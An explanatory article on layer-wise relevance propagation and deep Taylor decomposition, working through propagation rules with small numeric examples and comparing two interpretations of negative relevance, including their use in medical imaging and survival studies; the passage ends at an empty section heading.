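# What negative relevance means in layer-wise relevance propagation and deep Taylor decomposition

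## How relevance propagation divides a prediction among the inputs

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains single predictions of a neural network. It divides the score that the network computed for one input, such as the score for "castle" on a photograph, among the parts of that input, so each pixel gets a number called its relevance. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced the method for image classifiers in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. Several of them soon added deep Taylor decomposition, a mathematical framework that derives some of LRP's formulas from Taylor expansions of single neurons. LRP has since spread beyond images. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, cite recent uses on Transformers, the architecture behind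 most language models. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, applied it to a network that forecasts a small chaotic system from meteorology.

Many relevance values are negative. Researchers who use the same formulas disagree about what these negative values mean, and their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing how the values arise.

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron takes the values of the units in the layer below, multiplies each value by a weight fixed during training, and adds up the products, usually together with a constant called the bias. The contribution of input $i$ to neuron $k$ is the product $z_{ik} = x_i w_{ik}$. In most of the networks discussed here, the neuron then applies a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps a positive total and replaces a negative one with zero. The last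 layer has one neuron per class, whose value is the class's logit, its score before a further function turns all the scores into probabilities. LRP normally starts from the logit, as Samek, Arras and colleagues describe in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*.

For example, a ReLU neuron might have three inputs with values 2, 1 and 3 and weights 2, 1 and −1. The inputs then contribute 4, 1 and −3, which add up to 2, and the ReLU leaves this sum unchanged. If the neuron is the output, its relevance is also 2, and the propagation rule determines how much of that relevance each input gets.

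### Conservation and the basic rule

Bach and colleagues did not begin with a formula. They began with a constraint, conservation: the relevances in every layer must add up to the score under explanation,

$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_k R_k = \sum_i R_i = \dots$$

where $R_k$ is the relevance of a neuron in one layer and $R_i$ that of a unit in the layer below. Relevance moves down the network one layer at a time, from the output to the pixels, and none should appear or disappear on the way.

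Conservation alone does little to determine how the score is divided. Bach and colleagues gave a counterexample that divides it in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. In the example above, the inputs would get 1, 0.25 and 0.75, which add up to 2 as required. But the third input would have positive relevance even though it pulled the total down, and in general every input's relevance would have the same sign as the prediction. Bach and colleagues judged this unrealistic for many classification problems and preferred a division that preserves the sign of each contribution.

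The basic rule does that. Input $i$ receives from neuron $k$ the share

$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = \frac{z_{ik}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'k}}\, R_k$$

and an input that feeds several neurons adds up what it receives from each of them. For the single neuron the shares are 4/2, 1/2 and −3/2, and multiplying by the relevance of 2 gives 4, 1 and −3. The relevances are simply the contributions. This coincidence holds whenever a neuron's relevance equals its total. If the relevance arriving from above were −2, because this neuron counted against the class further up, the same rule would give −4, −1 and +3, so a negative contribution can also end in positive relevance.

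With a bias of 1, the neuron's total would be 3. If its relevance were also 3, the inputs would still get 4, 1 and −3, and the remaining 1 would go to the bias. Conservation over the inputs is therefore only approximate in networks with biases. The examples below leave biases out.

### The other rules

The basic rule divides by the neuron's total, which can lie close to zero when large positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. Had the third contribution been −4.9, the total would have been 0.1, and a relevance of 2 arriving from above would have split into 80, 20 and −98. The epsilon rule prevents such explosions by adding a small constant $\varepsilon$, with the sign of the total, to the denominator:

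$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = \frac{z_{ik}}{z_k + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_k)}\, R_k, \qquad z_k = \sum_{i'} z_{i'k}$$

The constant $\varepsilon$ absorbs some of the relevance but doesn't change the signs of the shares. With an exaggerated $\varepsilon$ of 2, the original neuron passes down 2, 0.5 and −1.5, which add up to 1, half of the relevance it received.

Bach and colleagues offered the alpha-beta rule as a stabiliser without this leak, and as a way to control by hand how much positive and negative evidence count. It splits relevance separately over the positive contributions, $z^+$, and the negative ones, $z^-$:

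$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = \left(\alpha\,\frac{z_{ik}^+}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'k}^+} \;-\; \beta\,\frac{z_{ik}^-}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'k}^-}\right) R_k, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1$$

With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the positive contributions share a relevance of 4, twice the neuron's own, in the proportion 4 to 1. The single negative contribution gets −2. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, recommended this setting because it produces sharp heatmaps and lets contradicting evidence appear as negative relevance. Oddly, the negative contributions always receive $-\beta R_k$ in total, however weak they are. If the third contribution were only −0.1, the neuron's total would be 4.9, and the setting (2, 1) would turn the −0.1 into a relevance of −4.9.

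The original paper uses different notation. It adds the two terms and requires $\alpha + \beta = 1$, so today's (2, 1) corresponds to (2, −1) in the paper. Its example sets both parameters to one half, which would give the contribution of −3 a relevance of +1.

Setting $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ produces the z-plus rule, which ignores negative contributions altogether:

$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = \frac{z_{ik}^+}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'k}^+}\, R_k$$

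This rule comes from deep Taylor decomposition, where it follows from a particular choice of reference point for each neuron. It has no parameter to tune, and if the logit is positive, it never assigns negative relevance in any lower layer.

The gamma rule is a compromise, introduced to favour positive contributions without discarding the negative ones. It enlarges the positive weights by a factor of $1 + \gamma$ before splitting. For inputs that are not negative, this amounts to enlarging the positive contributions:

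$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = \frac{z_{ik} + \gamma z_{ik}^+}{\sum_{i'} \left(z_{i'k} + \gamma z_{i'k}^+\right)}\, R_k$$

Samek, Arras and colleagues give a practical reason for such a preference. In the convolutional layers of an image classifier, which apply the same small set of weights across the whole picture, the positive or negative effect of a single pixel is hard to determine, and letting a patch of pixels share relevance works better. At $\gamma = 0$ the formula is the basic rule. With $\gamma = 1$ the three numerators become 8, 2 and −3, their sum is 7, and the relevances are about 2.29, 0.57 and −0.86. As $\gamma$ grows the negative relevance shrinks, to about −0.13 at $\gamma = 9$, and in the limit the rule becomes z-plus. Binder and colleagues point out that a small $\gamma$ does not guarantee stability, since the denominator can still come close to zero.

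| Rule | Contribution 4 | Contribution 1 | Contribution −3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 4 | 1 | −3 | 2 |
| Epsilon, ε = 2 | 2 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 1 |
| Alpha-beta (2, 1) | 3.2 | 0.8 | −2 | 2 |
| Z-plus | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 2 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 2.29 | 0.57 | −0.86 | 2 |

The first input gets four times as much relevance as the second in every row. The rules differ in how much relevance they give the third input. Conservation requires the relevances to have the same sum under every rule, so a rule that assigns more negative relevance to the third input must assign more positive relevance to the other two.

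### Why the basic rule amounts to gradient times input

The gradient of a logit with respect to an input is how much the logit changes per unit of change in that input, for very small changes. Multiplying the gradient by the input's value gives a simpler explanation method, called gradient times input. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) showed that the basic rule produces exactly the same numbers as this method in a network of ReLU neurons.

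The derivation is short. Take two layers, with input $i$ feeding hidden neuron $j$ and hidden neuron $j$ feeding the logit $k$. For an active neuron the sum of contributions equals its activation $a_j$, so the lower share is $x_i w_{ij} / a_j$. The upper share is $a_j w_{jk} / a_k$. When the rule multiplies the two, $a_j$ cancels. The starting relevance is the logit $a_k$ itself, and this cancels the last denominator. What remains is

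$$R_i = x_i \sum_j w_{ij} w_{jk}$$

with the sum running over the active hidden neurons. A ReLU has gradient 1 when it is active and 0 when it is not, so the sum of weight products is precisely the gradient. An inactive neuron has an activation of zero and gets no relevance, which agrees with its gradient of zero. More layers add more factors, and all the intermediate activations cancel in the same way.

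We can check this by adding a second hidden neuron to the example above. The inputs are still 2, 1 and 3, and the existing neuron, A, still has an activation of 2. The new neuron, B, has weights 1, 2 and −1, so its contributions are 2, 2 and −3 and its activation is 1. The logit is three times A's activation minus twice B's, or 6 − 2 = 4. The basic rule assigns 6 to A and −2 to B. The inputs receive 12, 3 and −9 from A and −4, −4 and 6 from B. Their totals are 8, −1 and −3, which add up to 4. The gradients of the logit with respect to the inputs are 4, −1 and −1, and multiplying them by the input values also gives 8, −1 and −3.

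The second input contributes positively to both hidden neurons, but its relevance is negative because it contributes more to B than to A, and B lowers the logit. The z-plus rule would give this input a relevance of +0.8, so in a network with more than one layer, the choice of rule can change the sign of a relevance as well as its size.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, stated the equivalence as a formal proposition for the epsilon rule as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, and made clear that it depends on the ReLU. In their tests, the epsilon rule failed to produce meaningful results with sigmoid neurons, which give a nonzero output when their total input is zero. The equivalence is also useful in practice, because gradient times input contains no fraction and so needs no stabilising. *A Close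 Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) stresses this advantage over running the epsilon rule explicitly.

The equivalence helps explain negative relevance because gradient times input can be defined without reference to relevance. If an input's value is positive, negative relevance under the basic rule means that slightly increasing the input would lower the logit. If the value is negative, as it is for a black pixel in networks that code black as −1 and white as +1, negative relevance means that slightly increasing the input would raise the logit. The equivalence also implies a weakness, because the gradients of deep networks vary erratically from one input to the next. Samek, Arras and colleagues therefore advise using the basic rule only for simple functions, such as the topmost layers of an image classifier. Of the other rules in the table, only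 the epsilon and gamma rules reduce to gradient times input, and only as $\varepsilon$ or $\gamma$ goes to zero.

### From numbers to heatmaps

Relevances are usually shown as a heatmap, in which the colour of each pixel shows its relevance. Red usually means positive, blue negative, and white or another neutral colour zero. Montavon's *Tutorial* (2016) gives a typical example, in which VGG-16, a standard image classifier, is applied to a photograph of a castle in a street. The logit for "castle" is 11.029, ahead of "church" at 9.522. Montavon applies the basic rule in the top layers, the epsilon rule in the middle, the gamma rule with $\gamma = 0.25$ in the lower layers and a special rule for the pixels. In the heatmap, the outline of the castle is red, while a traffic sign and a roof on the left are blue, which Montavon interprets as a negative effect on the "castle" neuron.

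The colours of a relevance map depend on display choices unrelated to the network. *Visualizing Results*, in the documentation for the LRP software library Zennit, warns about scaling. Under symmetric scaling, white stands for zero, and equally strong red and blue stand for equal amounts of positive and negative relevance. Zennit's default instead stretches the colours from the lowest value to the highest. If relevances run from −0.5 to 1, white then falls at 0.25, and pixels with zero or slightly positive relevance look bluish, so the map looks mostly negative when it is not.

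Other choices remove the sign before the relevance is displayed. Each of a pixel's three colour channels has its own relevance. These values are usually added together, so a positive and a negative value can cancel and leave the pixel white. Some authors plot absolute values. Higgs and colleagues did this in their summary plots, although they noted that the families of explanation methods they compared differed most sharply in sign.

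When readers can see the sign of a relevance score, they are tempted to treat it as a direct explanation of the model's reasons. For example, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) says that a bold watermark in one image had "a negative contribution, possibly leading to a false classification".

The arithmetic behind such a statement is simple for the single neuron. The third input has a negative weight, and without that input the total would have been 5 instead of 2. But training can produce a negative weight for different reasons. The third input may be typical of another class. Or it may measure a disturbance that has also inflated the first input, in which case the network subtracts it to correct for the disturbance, and the third input by itself has no bearing on the class. The contributions would be 4, 1 and −3 in either case,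 so a reader cannot tell from the −3 alone why the weight is negative.

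## The view that negative relevance is evidence against the class

Bach and colleagues interpreted the sign of relevance before they wrote down any propagation rule. They took negative relevance at a pixel as evidence against the presence of the structure that the classifier is meant to detect, and positive relevance as evidence for it. They described agreement with this reading as a basic constraint on their work. The reading concerns only the direction in which an input moved the score, not why training made a weight negative, which makes it easier to defend than it might seem.

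### Evidence measured from the decision threshold

Evidence for or against something has to be measured from a neutral point. Bach and colleagues used the point where the classifier's real-valued output $f(x)$ is zero. A positive output means that the structure is present, and a negative output means that it is absent. If the classifier outputs a probability, subtracting 0.5 moves the threshold to zero. The classifier is most uncertain at $f(x) = 0$, and the relevances should explain how the pixels moved the score from there to its actual value. A relevance of −3 then means that a pixel moved the score three units toward "absent".

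This is why they rejected the rule that divides the score in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution, which gives every input the same sign as the prediction. Under that rule, if a cat detector gave a photograph of a dog a negative score, the fur would count as evidence against "cat" along with the snout, even though cats also have fur.

Two small calculations show problems with the absolute rule. Suppose three inputs contribute 4, 1 and −4.9. The score is 0.1, and the rule makes all three relevances positive. If the third contribution drops to −5.1, the score becomes −0.1 and all three relevances turn negative, although the first two contributions have not changed. The rule also hides evidence against the class. Contributions of 4, 1 and −3 produce relevances of 1, 0.25 and 0.75, and so do contributions of 1, 0.25 and 0.75. Yet the third input cancels more than half of the support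 for the class in the first case and adds to it in the second. A signed division gives the two cases different relevances.

### Why the reading is exact for a linear model

For a linear model without a bias, the signed reading is more than an intuition. The score is

$$f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$$

and the basic rule gives each input its own term, $R_i = w_i x_i$. When all inputs are zero, the score is zero, so the sum starts exactly at the threshold. Each input then shifts the score by its relevance, and the shift is the same whatever the other inputs are and in whatever order we add them. If $R_i$ is negative, the score is lower by exactly that amount than it would have been with $x_i = 0$. There is nothing left for the word "against" to mean that the number doesn't capture.

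A Taylor expansion gives the same result. Bach and colleagues proposed expanding the classifier around a root point, an input $x_0$ at which the score is zero. Each pixel's relevance is the slope at that point times the difference between the pixel's value and its value at the root point. If the root point is the all-zero input, the slope is $w_i$ and the difference is $x_i$, so the product is again the contribution. But a linear model has many other root points, and expanding around them divides the score among the pixels differently.

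A bias can give positive relevance to an input that lowered the score. In their linear example, Bach and colleagues spread the bias $b$ evenly over the $V$ inputs, so each relevance is $b/V + w_i x_i$. With contributions of 4, 1 and −0.5 and a bias of 3, the relevances are 5, 2 and 0.5. The basic rule avoids this by giving the bias its own share, but then the relevances of the inputs no longer add up to the whole score.

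### Sign switching and the double negative

In a deeper network, most inputs affect the score through other neurons, some of which count against the class. The sign of an input's relevance therefore depends on several steps. The basic rule multiplies every contribution to a neuron by the same factor, the neuron's relevance divided by the total of those contributions. An input therefore receives relevance of the same sign as the neuron's if its contribution has the same sign as the total, and relevance of the opposite sign if its contribution opposes the total. Bach and colleagues identified this sign switching as the difference between their rule and the absolute rule.

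At the output, sign switching means that negative relevance still marks evidence against the class even when the classifier rejects the image. For example, contributions of 4, 1 and −6 add up to −1, which is also the starting relevance. The first two contributions have the opposite sign to the total, so their relevance switches from negative to positive. The three inputs receive 4, 1 and −6, and the evidence for the class therefore still has a positive score.

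One layer further down, the same mechanism produces double negatives. Consider a ReLU neuron with relevance −1 and two inputs that contribute −1 and +2. The total is 1, so the inputs receive

$$\frac{-1}{1} \cdot (-1) = +1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{2}{1} \cdot (-1) = -2$$

The first input inhibits a neuron that opposes the class, and the input's relevance is positive. In a network that scores an image for the digit 4, the neuron might respond to the closed top of a 9, and the inhibiting input might come from the gap at the top of the 4. Counting that gap in favour of "4" makes sense.

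Both relevances in this example have the correct sign, but only one matches the size of its input's effect on the logit, whereas in the linear model the match is always exact. Suppose the logit is 4 minus this neuron's activation, which makes it 3. Without the inhibiting input, the activation would be 2 and the logit would also be 2, so this input raised the logit by 1, which equals its relevance. Without the exciting input, the neuron's total would be −1, the ReLU would turn it into zero, and the logit would be 4. This input therefore lowered the logit by 1, but its relevance is −2.

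Stronger inhibition causes a bigger problem. If the first input contributed −3 instead of −1, it would reduce the opposing neuron's activation to zero and raise the logit from 2 to 4. But an inactive neuron has no relevance to pass down, so the basic rule would give the input no relevance for suppressing the neuron entirely, even though it counts partial suppression as evidence for the class.

Bach and colleagues formally require only that LRP conserve relevance, not that it switch signs. They suggested, as an optional addition, that when a neuron's total and relevance are both positive, a larger positive contribution should never receive less relevance than a smaller one. This orders the supporting inputs but leaves open how to treat the opposing ones. A rule that never switches signs, such as z-plus, therefore still counts as LRP, and the meaning Bach and colleagues gave to negative relevance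 is not part of the method's formal definition.

### Digits, circles and aeroplane tails

Bach and colleagues tested their interpretation mainly on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They chose it because, with only ten classes, people can easily judge both positive and negative evidence. For example, people can recognise a 1 by its vertical bar and by the absence of the horizontal stroke that would make it a 7.

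Their main networks had three hidden layers of 1,296 neurons each. They trained these networks on shifted and noisy digits, so the networks had to rely more on shape than position, and coded white pixels as −1 so that blank areas could also carry evidence. They applied the basic rule without a stabiliser to the same image for different classes. For an image of a 4, the blank area at the top had strongly positive relevance for "4" and negative relevance for "9", since a 9 would have a stroke there. For a 3, the missing connections on the left supported "3" and counted against "8", while the middle stroke supported both. The pattern was similar with ReLU and hyperbolic tangent neurons, and in networks with 97.0% and 99.2% accuracy. Flipping the negatively scored pixels also pushed the digits towards the other class.

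When a smaller network was given an image of a 2, the lower part of the digit, which resembles a 6, received strong positive relevance for the class "6". The upper arc, which a 6 lacks, received negative relevance that outweighed the positive relevance, and the score for "6" was negative. Such a map shows both why the network might have classified the digit as a 6 and why it didn't.

These cases are convincing but easy. Bach and colleagues conceded that digits favour their method somewhat, because people and classifiers probably learn similar things about simple shapes. In addition, a ten-class network picks the class with the highest logit, so a logit of zero is not the decision threshold that the original argument relied on.

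Their experiments with an older kind of image classifier are harder to interpret. In one, the classifier had to detect polygons in artificial images. Pixels near polygons received positive relevance, pixels near circles weakly negative relevance, and empty regions values near zero. The training labels counted an image as positive whenever it contained a polygon, with or without circles, so a circle did not rule out a polygon. Although the result seems to confirm the reading, the negative relevance can only mean that the classifier had learned to lower its score for circles. On photographs, the tails of aeroplanes consistently received negative relevance for the class "aeroplane". A tail is clearly not evidence against an aeroplane, but that classifier may have treated it as such, and the reading is only about how the classifier behaves.

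### How medical researchers use the reading

This interpretation suits medicine, since a doctor wants to know the evidence for and against a diagnosis. Hägele, Seegerer and colleagues (2020) adopted it in *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*. They trained networks to distinguish tumour from healthy tissue in microscope images of skin, breast and lung cancer. In their heatmaps, red pixels count as evidence for the class "cancer" and blue pixels as evidence against it.

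They used the epsilon rule, with $\varepsilon = 1$, for the final classification layer and the z-plus rule for the convolutional layers below. With this combination, negative relevance can originate only in the classification layer, which assigns it to features with a negative weight for "cancer". The z-plus rule then passes each feature's relevance down without changing its sign. A blue pixel therefore helped to activate features that count against cancer. Because the sign cannot flip within the convolutional layers, a pixel receives no positive relevance for suppressing a feature typical of healthy tissue.

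Hägele and colleagues tested only positive relevance quantitatively. They set aside all negative values, then measured how well the remaining relevance picked out the cancer cells among 8,486 cells that a pathologist had marked. It did so clearly better than chance for all three tumour types. They did not check whether the blue areas, where relevance was negative, were the ones a pathologist would call healthy.

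Another of their experiments shows that the amount of negative relevance can depend on training. They trained one skin cancer network on equal shares of tumour and healthy patches and another on batches with 80% tumour. The first produced a mixture of positive and negative relevance, and the second produced almost only positive relevance on the same tissue. Since the propagation rules were identical, the difference must have come from the networks. A negative score here describes how a particular network weighted the tissue, which can change with the balance of classes in its training data.

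Böhle, Eitel and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions*, accepted that there can be evidence against a diagnosis, but left it out of most of their maps. Their network classified brain scans as showing Alzheimer's disease or not, with about 88% accuracy on new patients. They reasoned that a healthy-looking area might inhibit the Alzheimer's score. They explained the network's decisions with the alpha-beta rule and set $\beta = 0$ for their main results, which turns it into the z-plus rule. Because the Alzheimer's score lies between 0 and 1, no part of the brain can then receive negative relevance, and healthy people just have less positive relevance.

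Böhle and colleagues made this choice because early Alzheimer's disease can affect small areas surrounded by healthy tissue, and with a larger $\beta$ the inhibition from the surroundings can reduce the relevance of the damaged spot. They also tried values of $\beta$ up to 1, which allow negative relevance, and found sparser maps. Among correctly classified patients, those with a smaller hippocampus, a brain region that shrinks in Alzheimer's disease, tended to have more relevance there. The correlation weakened from −0.56 at $\beta = 0$ to −0.36 at $\beta = 1$, which they took as support for low values of $\beta$. This is a good argument for leaving inhibition out when the aim is to locate damage, but it can't show whether the network treats areas with negative relevance as healthy.

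Keyl, Keyl and colleagues (2025) make fuller use of the sign in *Decoding pan-cancer treatment outcomes using multimodal real-world data and explainable artificial intelligence*. They trained a network to predict the survival of 15,726 cancer patients from 350 variables, including laboratory values, earlier diagnoses and body measurements from scans. The network outputs a risk, so negative relevance means that a variable contributed to a favourable prognosis. They used a generalised gamma rule with $\gamma = 0.01$, which is very close to the basic rule and allows negative values to arise in every layer.

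The scores apply to individual patients. In one patient, an elevated level of C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation and usually a bad sign, did not count as harmful, possibly because other blood values were reassuring. On average, though, the directions agreed with conventional statistics. Keyl and colleagues compared the slope of each variable's relevance with its effect in a Cox model, the standard regression for survival times, and found a correlation of 0.85 across all variables. This supports the sign much more strongly than a plausible heatmap does, because the Cox model separately estimates whether a variable raises or lowers the risk.

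Researchers have also applied this reading beyond classification, to models that predict quantities, where they have to choose the neutral point themselves. Hofmann, Goltermann and colleagues (2025), in *The utility of explainable AI for MRI analysis*, estimated people's age from brain scans and fixed the output bias at the average age of their sample. Negative relevance then counts as evidence for a brain younger than average. The results largely fit this interpretation. Relevance was higher where the fluid-filled ventricles were larger and, in most regions, lower where more grey matter remained.

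The sign of a relevance score can describe the network correctly and still mislead someone who takes it as a fact about the world. In the cancer study, gastritis and heart failure contributed on average to a favourable prognosis. Keyl and colleagues suspected that doctors record such minor conditions mainly when a patient has no acute, life-threatening problem. A record of gastritis was then evidence against a high risk for the network, even though the gastritis itself probably did nothing to lower that risk. The agreement with the Cox models doesn't rule out this explanation, because those models examined one variable at a time and would pick up the same association.

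## The view that a sound explanation has no negative relevance

Böhle and colleagues left negative relevance out of their brain maps for a practical reason, but deep Taylor decomposition also provides a theoretical reason to exclude it. Bach and colleagues had chosen LRP's rules largely by trial and error. In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015), Montavon, Bach and colleagues wanted to give those rules a mathematical foundation. They defined a correct heatmap as one that, among other things, has no negative values.

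### Conservative, positive and consistent heatmaps

The theory starts from a score $f(x)$ that is never negative. Montavon and colleagues treat it as the amount of some object in the image, such as a probability or a count, so a score of zero means the object is absent. For Bach and colleagues, zero meant the classifier was undecided, and a negative score meant the object was absent. Much of the disagreement about signs comes from this difference, because evidence can't push a score below zero when zero is its minimum.

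A heatmap is conservative if it meets LRP's conservation requirement, and positive if no pixel $p$ has negative relevance:

$$\sum_p R_p(x) = f(x), \qquad R_p(x) \geq 0 \ \text{ for every } p$$

A heatmap with both properties is consistent. Montavon and colleagues acknowledge that positivity requires assuming that the model is "devoid of contradictory evidence", meaning that no pixel counts against the detected object.

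A consistent heatmap must also be blank when the object is absent, because if the score is zero and no relevance is negative, every relevance must be zero. Montavon and colleagues want this blank heatmap and object to one in which positive and negative relevance merely cancel. For a linear model with contributions of 4, 1 and −5, the signed division gives those three numbers as relevances, while a consistent heatmap has zero for all three inputs.

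This makes sense for a detector. When a network detects no cat in a photograph, a map full of red and blue patches is of little use to someone asking where it detected one. But the map is blank both when the image contains nothing of interest and when strong evidence for a cat happens to balance strong evidence against one.

Consistency doesn't determine the explanation, either. Montavon and colleagues point out that spreading the score evenly over all pixels is consistent, and so is giving all of it to the first pixel. For a positive score, even the division by absolute size that Bach and colleagues rejected is consistent. The meaning of the relevances therefore has to come from the method that produces them, in this case a Taylor expansion.

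### Why the nearest root point gives no negative terms

Montavon and colleagues expand the score of an image $x$ around a root point $\tilde{x}$, as Bach and colleagues had proposed:

$$f(x) = \sum_p \underbrace{\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p}\Big|_{\tilde{x}} (x_p - \tilde{x}_p)}_{R_p(x)} + \varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ stands for the higher-order terms that the method leaves out. Montavon and colleagues illustrate a good root point with a photograph of a building. The root point is the same photograph with the building blurred and the trees and sky unchanged. Only the building can receive relevance, because only the building differs between the two images.

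To make this precise, they look for the root point nearest to $x$. Non-negative terms then follow in three steps.

1. The roots near $\tilde{x}$ form a surface on which $f$ is zero. If the line from $\tilde{x}$ to $x$ met this surface at a slant, sliding along the surface would bring the root closer to $x$. At the nearest root, the line must therefore be perpendicular to the surface.
2. The gradient of $f$ is also perpendicular to a surface on which $f$ is constant. The difference $x - \tilde{x}$ is therefore a multiple of the gradient, $x - \tilde{x} = t\,\nabla f(\tilde{x})$. The factor $t$ is positive, because $f$ rises from zero at the root to a positive value at $x$ and has no other root on the way.
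3. Substituting this into the relevance gives a square:

$$R_p(x) = t\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p}\Big|_{\tilde{x}}\right)^2 \geq 0$$

A smooth function that never falls below zero has zero slope wherever it equals zero, so all the terms would vanish there. The argument therefore works only for a function that crosses zero, or for a ReLU whose slope we take from its active side. The smooth approximation of the ReLU that Montavon and colleagues use for this claim does fall slightly below zero.

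The ReLU neuron with inputs 2, 1 and 3, weights 2, 1 and −1 and an output of 2 shows why the negative relevance disappears. Its nearest root is approximately (1.33, 0.67, 3.33). The differences between the actual input and the root are 0.67, 0.33 and −0.33, and multiplying them by the weights gives relevances of 1.33, 0.33 and 0.33. The third input still inhibits the neuron, but its relevance is positive because it is smaller than at the root and so inhibits the neuron less. The same input had a relevance of −3 under the basic rule, which in effect compares it with zero.

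### From search directions to propagation rules

For a whole network, finding the nearest root is slow and sometimes infeasible, and the neglected terms in $\varepsilon$ break conservation. Montavon and colleagues therefore decompose one neuron at a time. They begin with a network that has a single layer of ReLU neurons, whose activations $x_j$ it adds up to give the output. The activations can't be negative, so the only admissible root of their sum is the point where all of them are zero. Expanding around it gives each neuron a relevance equal to its activation:

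$$R_j = \max\Big(0, \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j\Big), \qquad b_j \leq 0$$

The biases $b_j$ must not be positive, so that an input of zeros always gives an output of zero. For an active neuron, the next step is to move from the input in some direction $v$ until the relevance reaches zero. Writing the root as $\tilde{x}_i = x_i - t v_i$ and setting the neuron's total to zero gives

$$t = \frac{R_j}{\sum_{i'} v_{i'} w_{i'j}}$$

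The slope with respect to input $i$ is $w_{ij}$ and the distance moved is $t v_i$, so the input receives

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{v_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} v_{i'} w_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

Every rule in the theory comes from this formula through a choice of $v$. If all inputs may take any value, the nearest root lies in the direction of the weights. Setting $v_i = w_{ij}$ gives the w-squared rule,

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{w_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i'} w_{i'j}^2}\,R_j$$

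which divides a neuron's relevance without regard to the values of its inputs.

Inputs from an earlier ReLU layer can't be negative, but the nearest root might have negative values. In that case, Montavon and colleagues shrink only the inputs with positive weights, so the direction is $v_i = x_i$ where $w_{ij}$ is positive and $v_i = 0$ elsewhere. If these inputs shrank all the way to zero, only negative contributions and a non-positive bias would remain, so the neuron's total must reach zero somewhere on the way. Substituting this direction gives the z-plus rule. For pixels with a fixed range of values, a third direction moves each pixel towards whichever end of the range lowers the neuron's total.

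| Rule | Direction $v$ | Root point | Relevances |
|---|---|---|---|
| W-squared | (2, 1, −1) | (1.33, 0.67, 3.33) | 1.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| Z-plus | (2, 1, 0) | (1.2, 0.6, 3) | 1.6, 0.4, 0 |
| Pixel range 0 to 5 | (2, 1, −2) | (1.43, 0.71, 3.57) | 1.14, 0.29, 0.57 |
| Basic | (2, 1, 3) | (0, 0, 0) | 4, 1, −3 |

The last row also appears in the theory, since Montavon and colleagues derive the basic rule in their supplement by moving straight from the input towards the origin. Taylor expansion alone therefore doesn't rule out negative relevance. Relevances stay non-negative when every product $v_i w_{ij}$ is non-negative, which depends on the direction chosen.

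The nearest-root argument also supports the z-plus rule less than it might seem to. In the example, the nearest root has no negative coordinates, so it would be admissible after a ReLU layer. It gives the third input a relevance of 0.33, whereas the z-plus rule uses a more distant root and gives that input zero. Montavon and colleagues acknowledge that their rules for restricted inputs don't generally find the nearest root.

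Deeper networks require one more assumption, because the relevance of a hidden neuron depends on all the layers above it and has no simple formula in terms of the layer below. Montavon and colleagues approximate it as the neuron's activation times a positive factor that hardly changes with the input. The relevance then behaves like a rescaled ReLU neuron, so the same rules apply, with z-plus in every layer except the first. They also trained a small model to predict each neuron's relevance, which produced heatmaps of similar quality.

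Their main test used images of two handwritten digits side by side. The network had to output 100 if one of them was a 0, 1, 2 or 3, and 0 otherwise, while ignoring a distractor digit between 4 and 9. Decomposing the whole network around its nearest root produced mostly positive relevance but left a large fraction of the score unassigned. Deep Taylor decomposition, with either the w-squared rule or the pixel-range rule, assigned the whole score and produced no negative relevance. The rules guarantee both results, so the test confirms the algebra but doesn't show that the network was free of contradictory evidence.

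In the same comparison, alpha-beta rules put negative relevance on the black areas of the digit images, and Montavon and colleagues list this among the artefacts. Bach and colleagues had treated blank areas, such as the gap at the top of a 4, as some of their best evidence. The two tasks differ, since such a gap matters more for telling a 4 from a 9 than for detecting a digit next to a distractor. Still, nobody checked whether blank areas lowered the score in the detection task, and without that check, calling their negative relevance an artefact assumes that a sound explanation has no negative relevance.

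### What happens when the logit is negative

Real classifiers often give negative logits to the classes they reject, and software will apply the z-plus rule to these logits without complaint. In the earlier example with contributions of 4, 1 and −6, the rule divides the logit of −1 over the positive contributions only:

$$\frac{4}{5}\cdot(-1) = -0.8, \qquad \frac{1}{5}\cdot(-1) = -0.2, \qquad 0$$

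The first input raised the logit the most and gets the most negative relevance. The third input is the only reason the logit is negative, and it gets none. Anyone who takes blue as evidence against the class will attribute the negative logit to the wrong input. Sign switching prevents this mistake under the basic rule.

Adding layers doesn't help, because the z-plus rule multiplies relevance only by non-negative shares. Every relevance in the network is therefore either zero or has the sign of the logit. In the earlier example, the hidden neurons A and B have activations of 2 and 1. If the logit is A's activation minus four times B's, it equals −2. The rule assigns all of the relevance to A, and the inputs receive −1.6, −0.4 and 0. The heatmap shows what activated A, the neuron that raised the logit, and doesn't reflect B at all.

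This limits where the interpretation of Montavon and colleagues applies, but it doesn't contradict the theory, because they only consider scores that are never negative. Böhle and colleagues stayed within those limits by explaining a probability, while Hägele and colleagues dropped the premise by using the epsilon rule in the last layer.

### Why a map without negative relevance barely depends on the class

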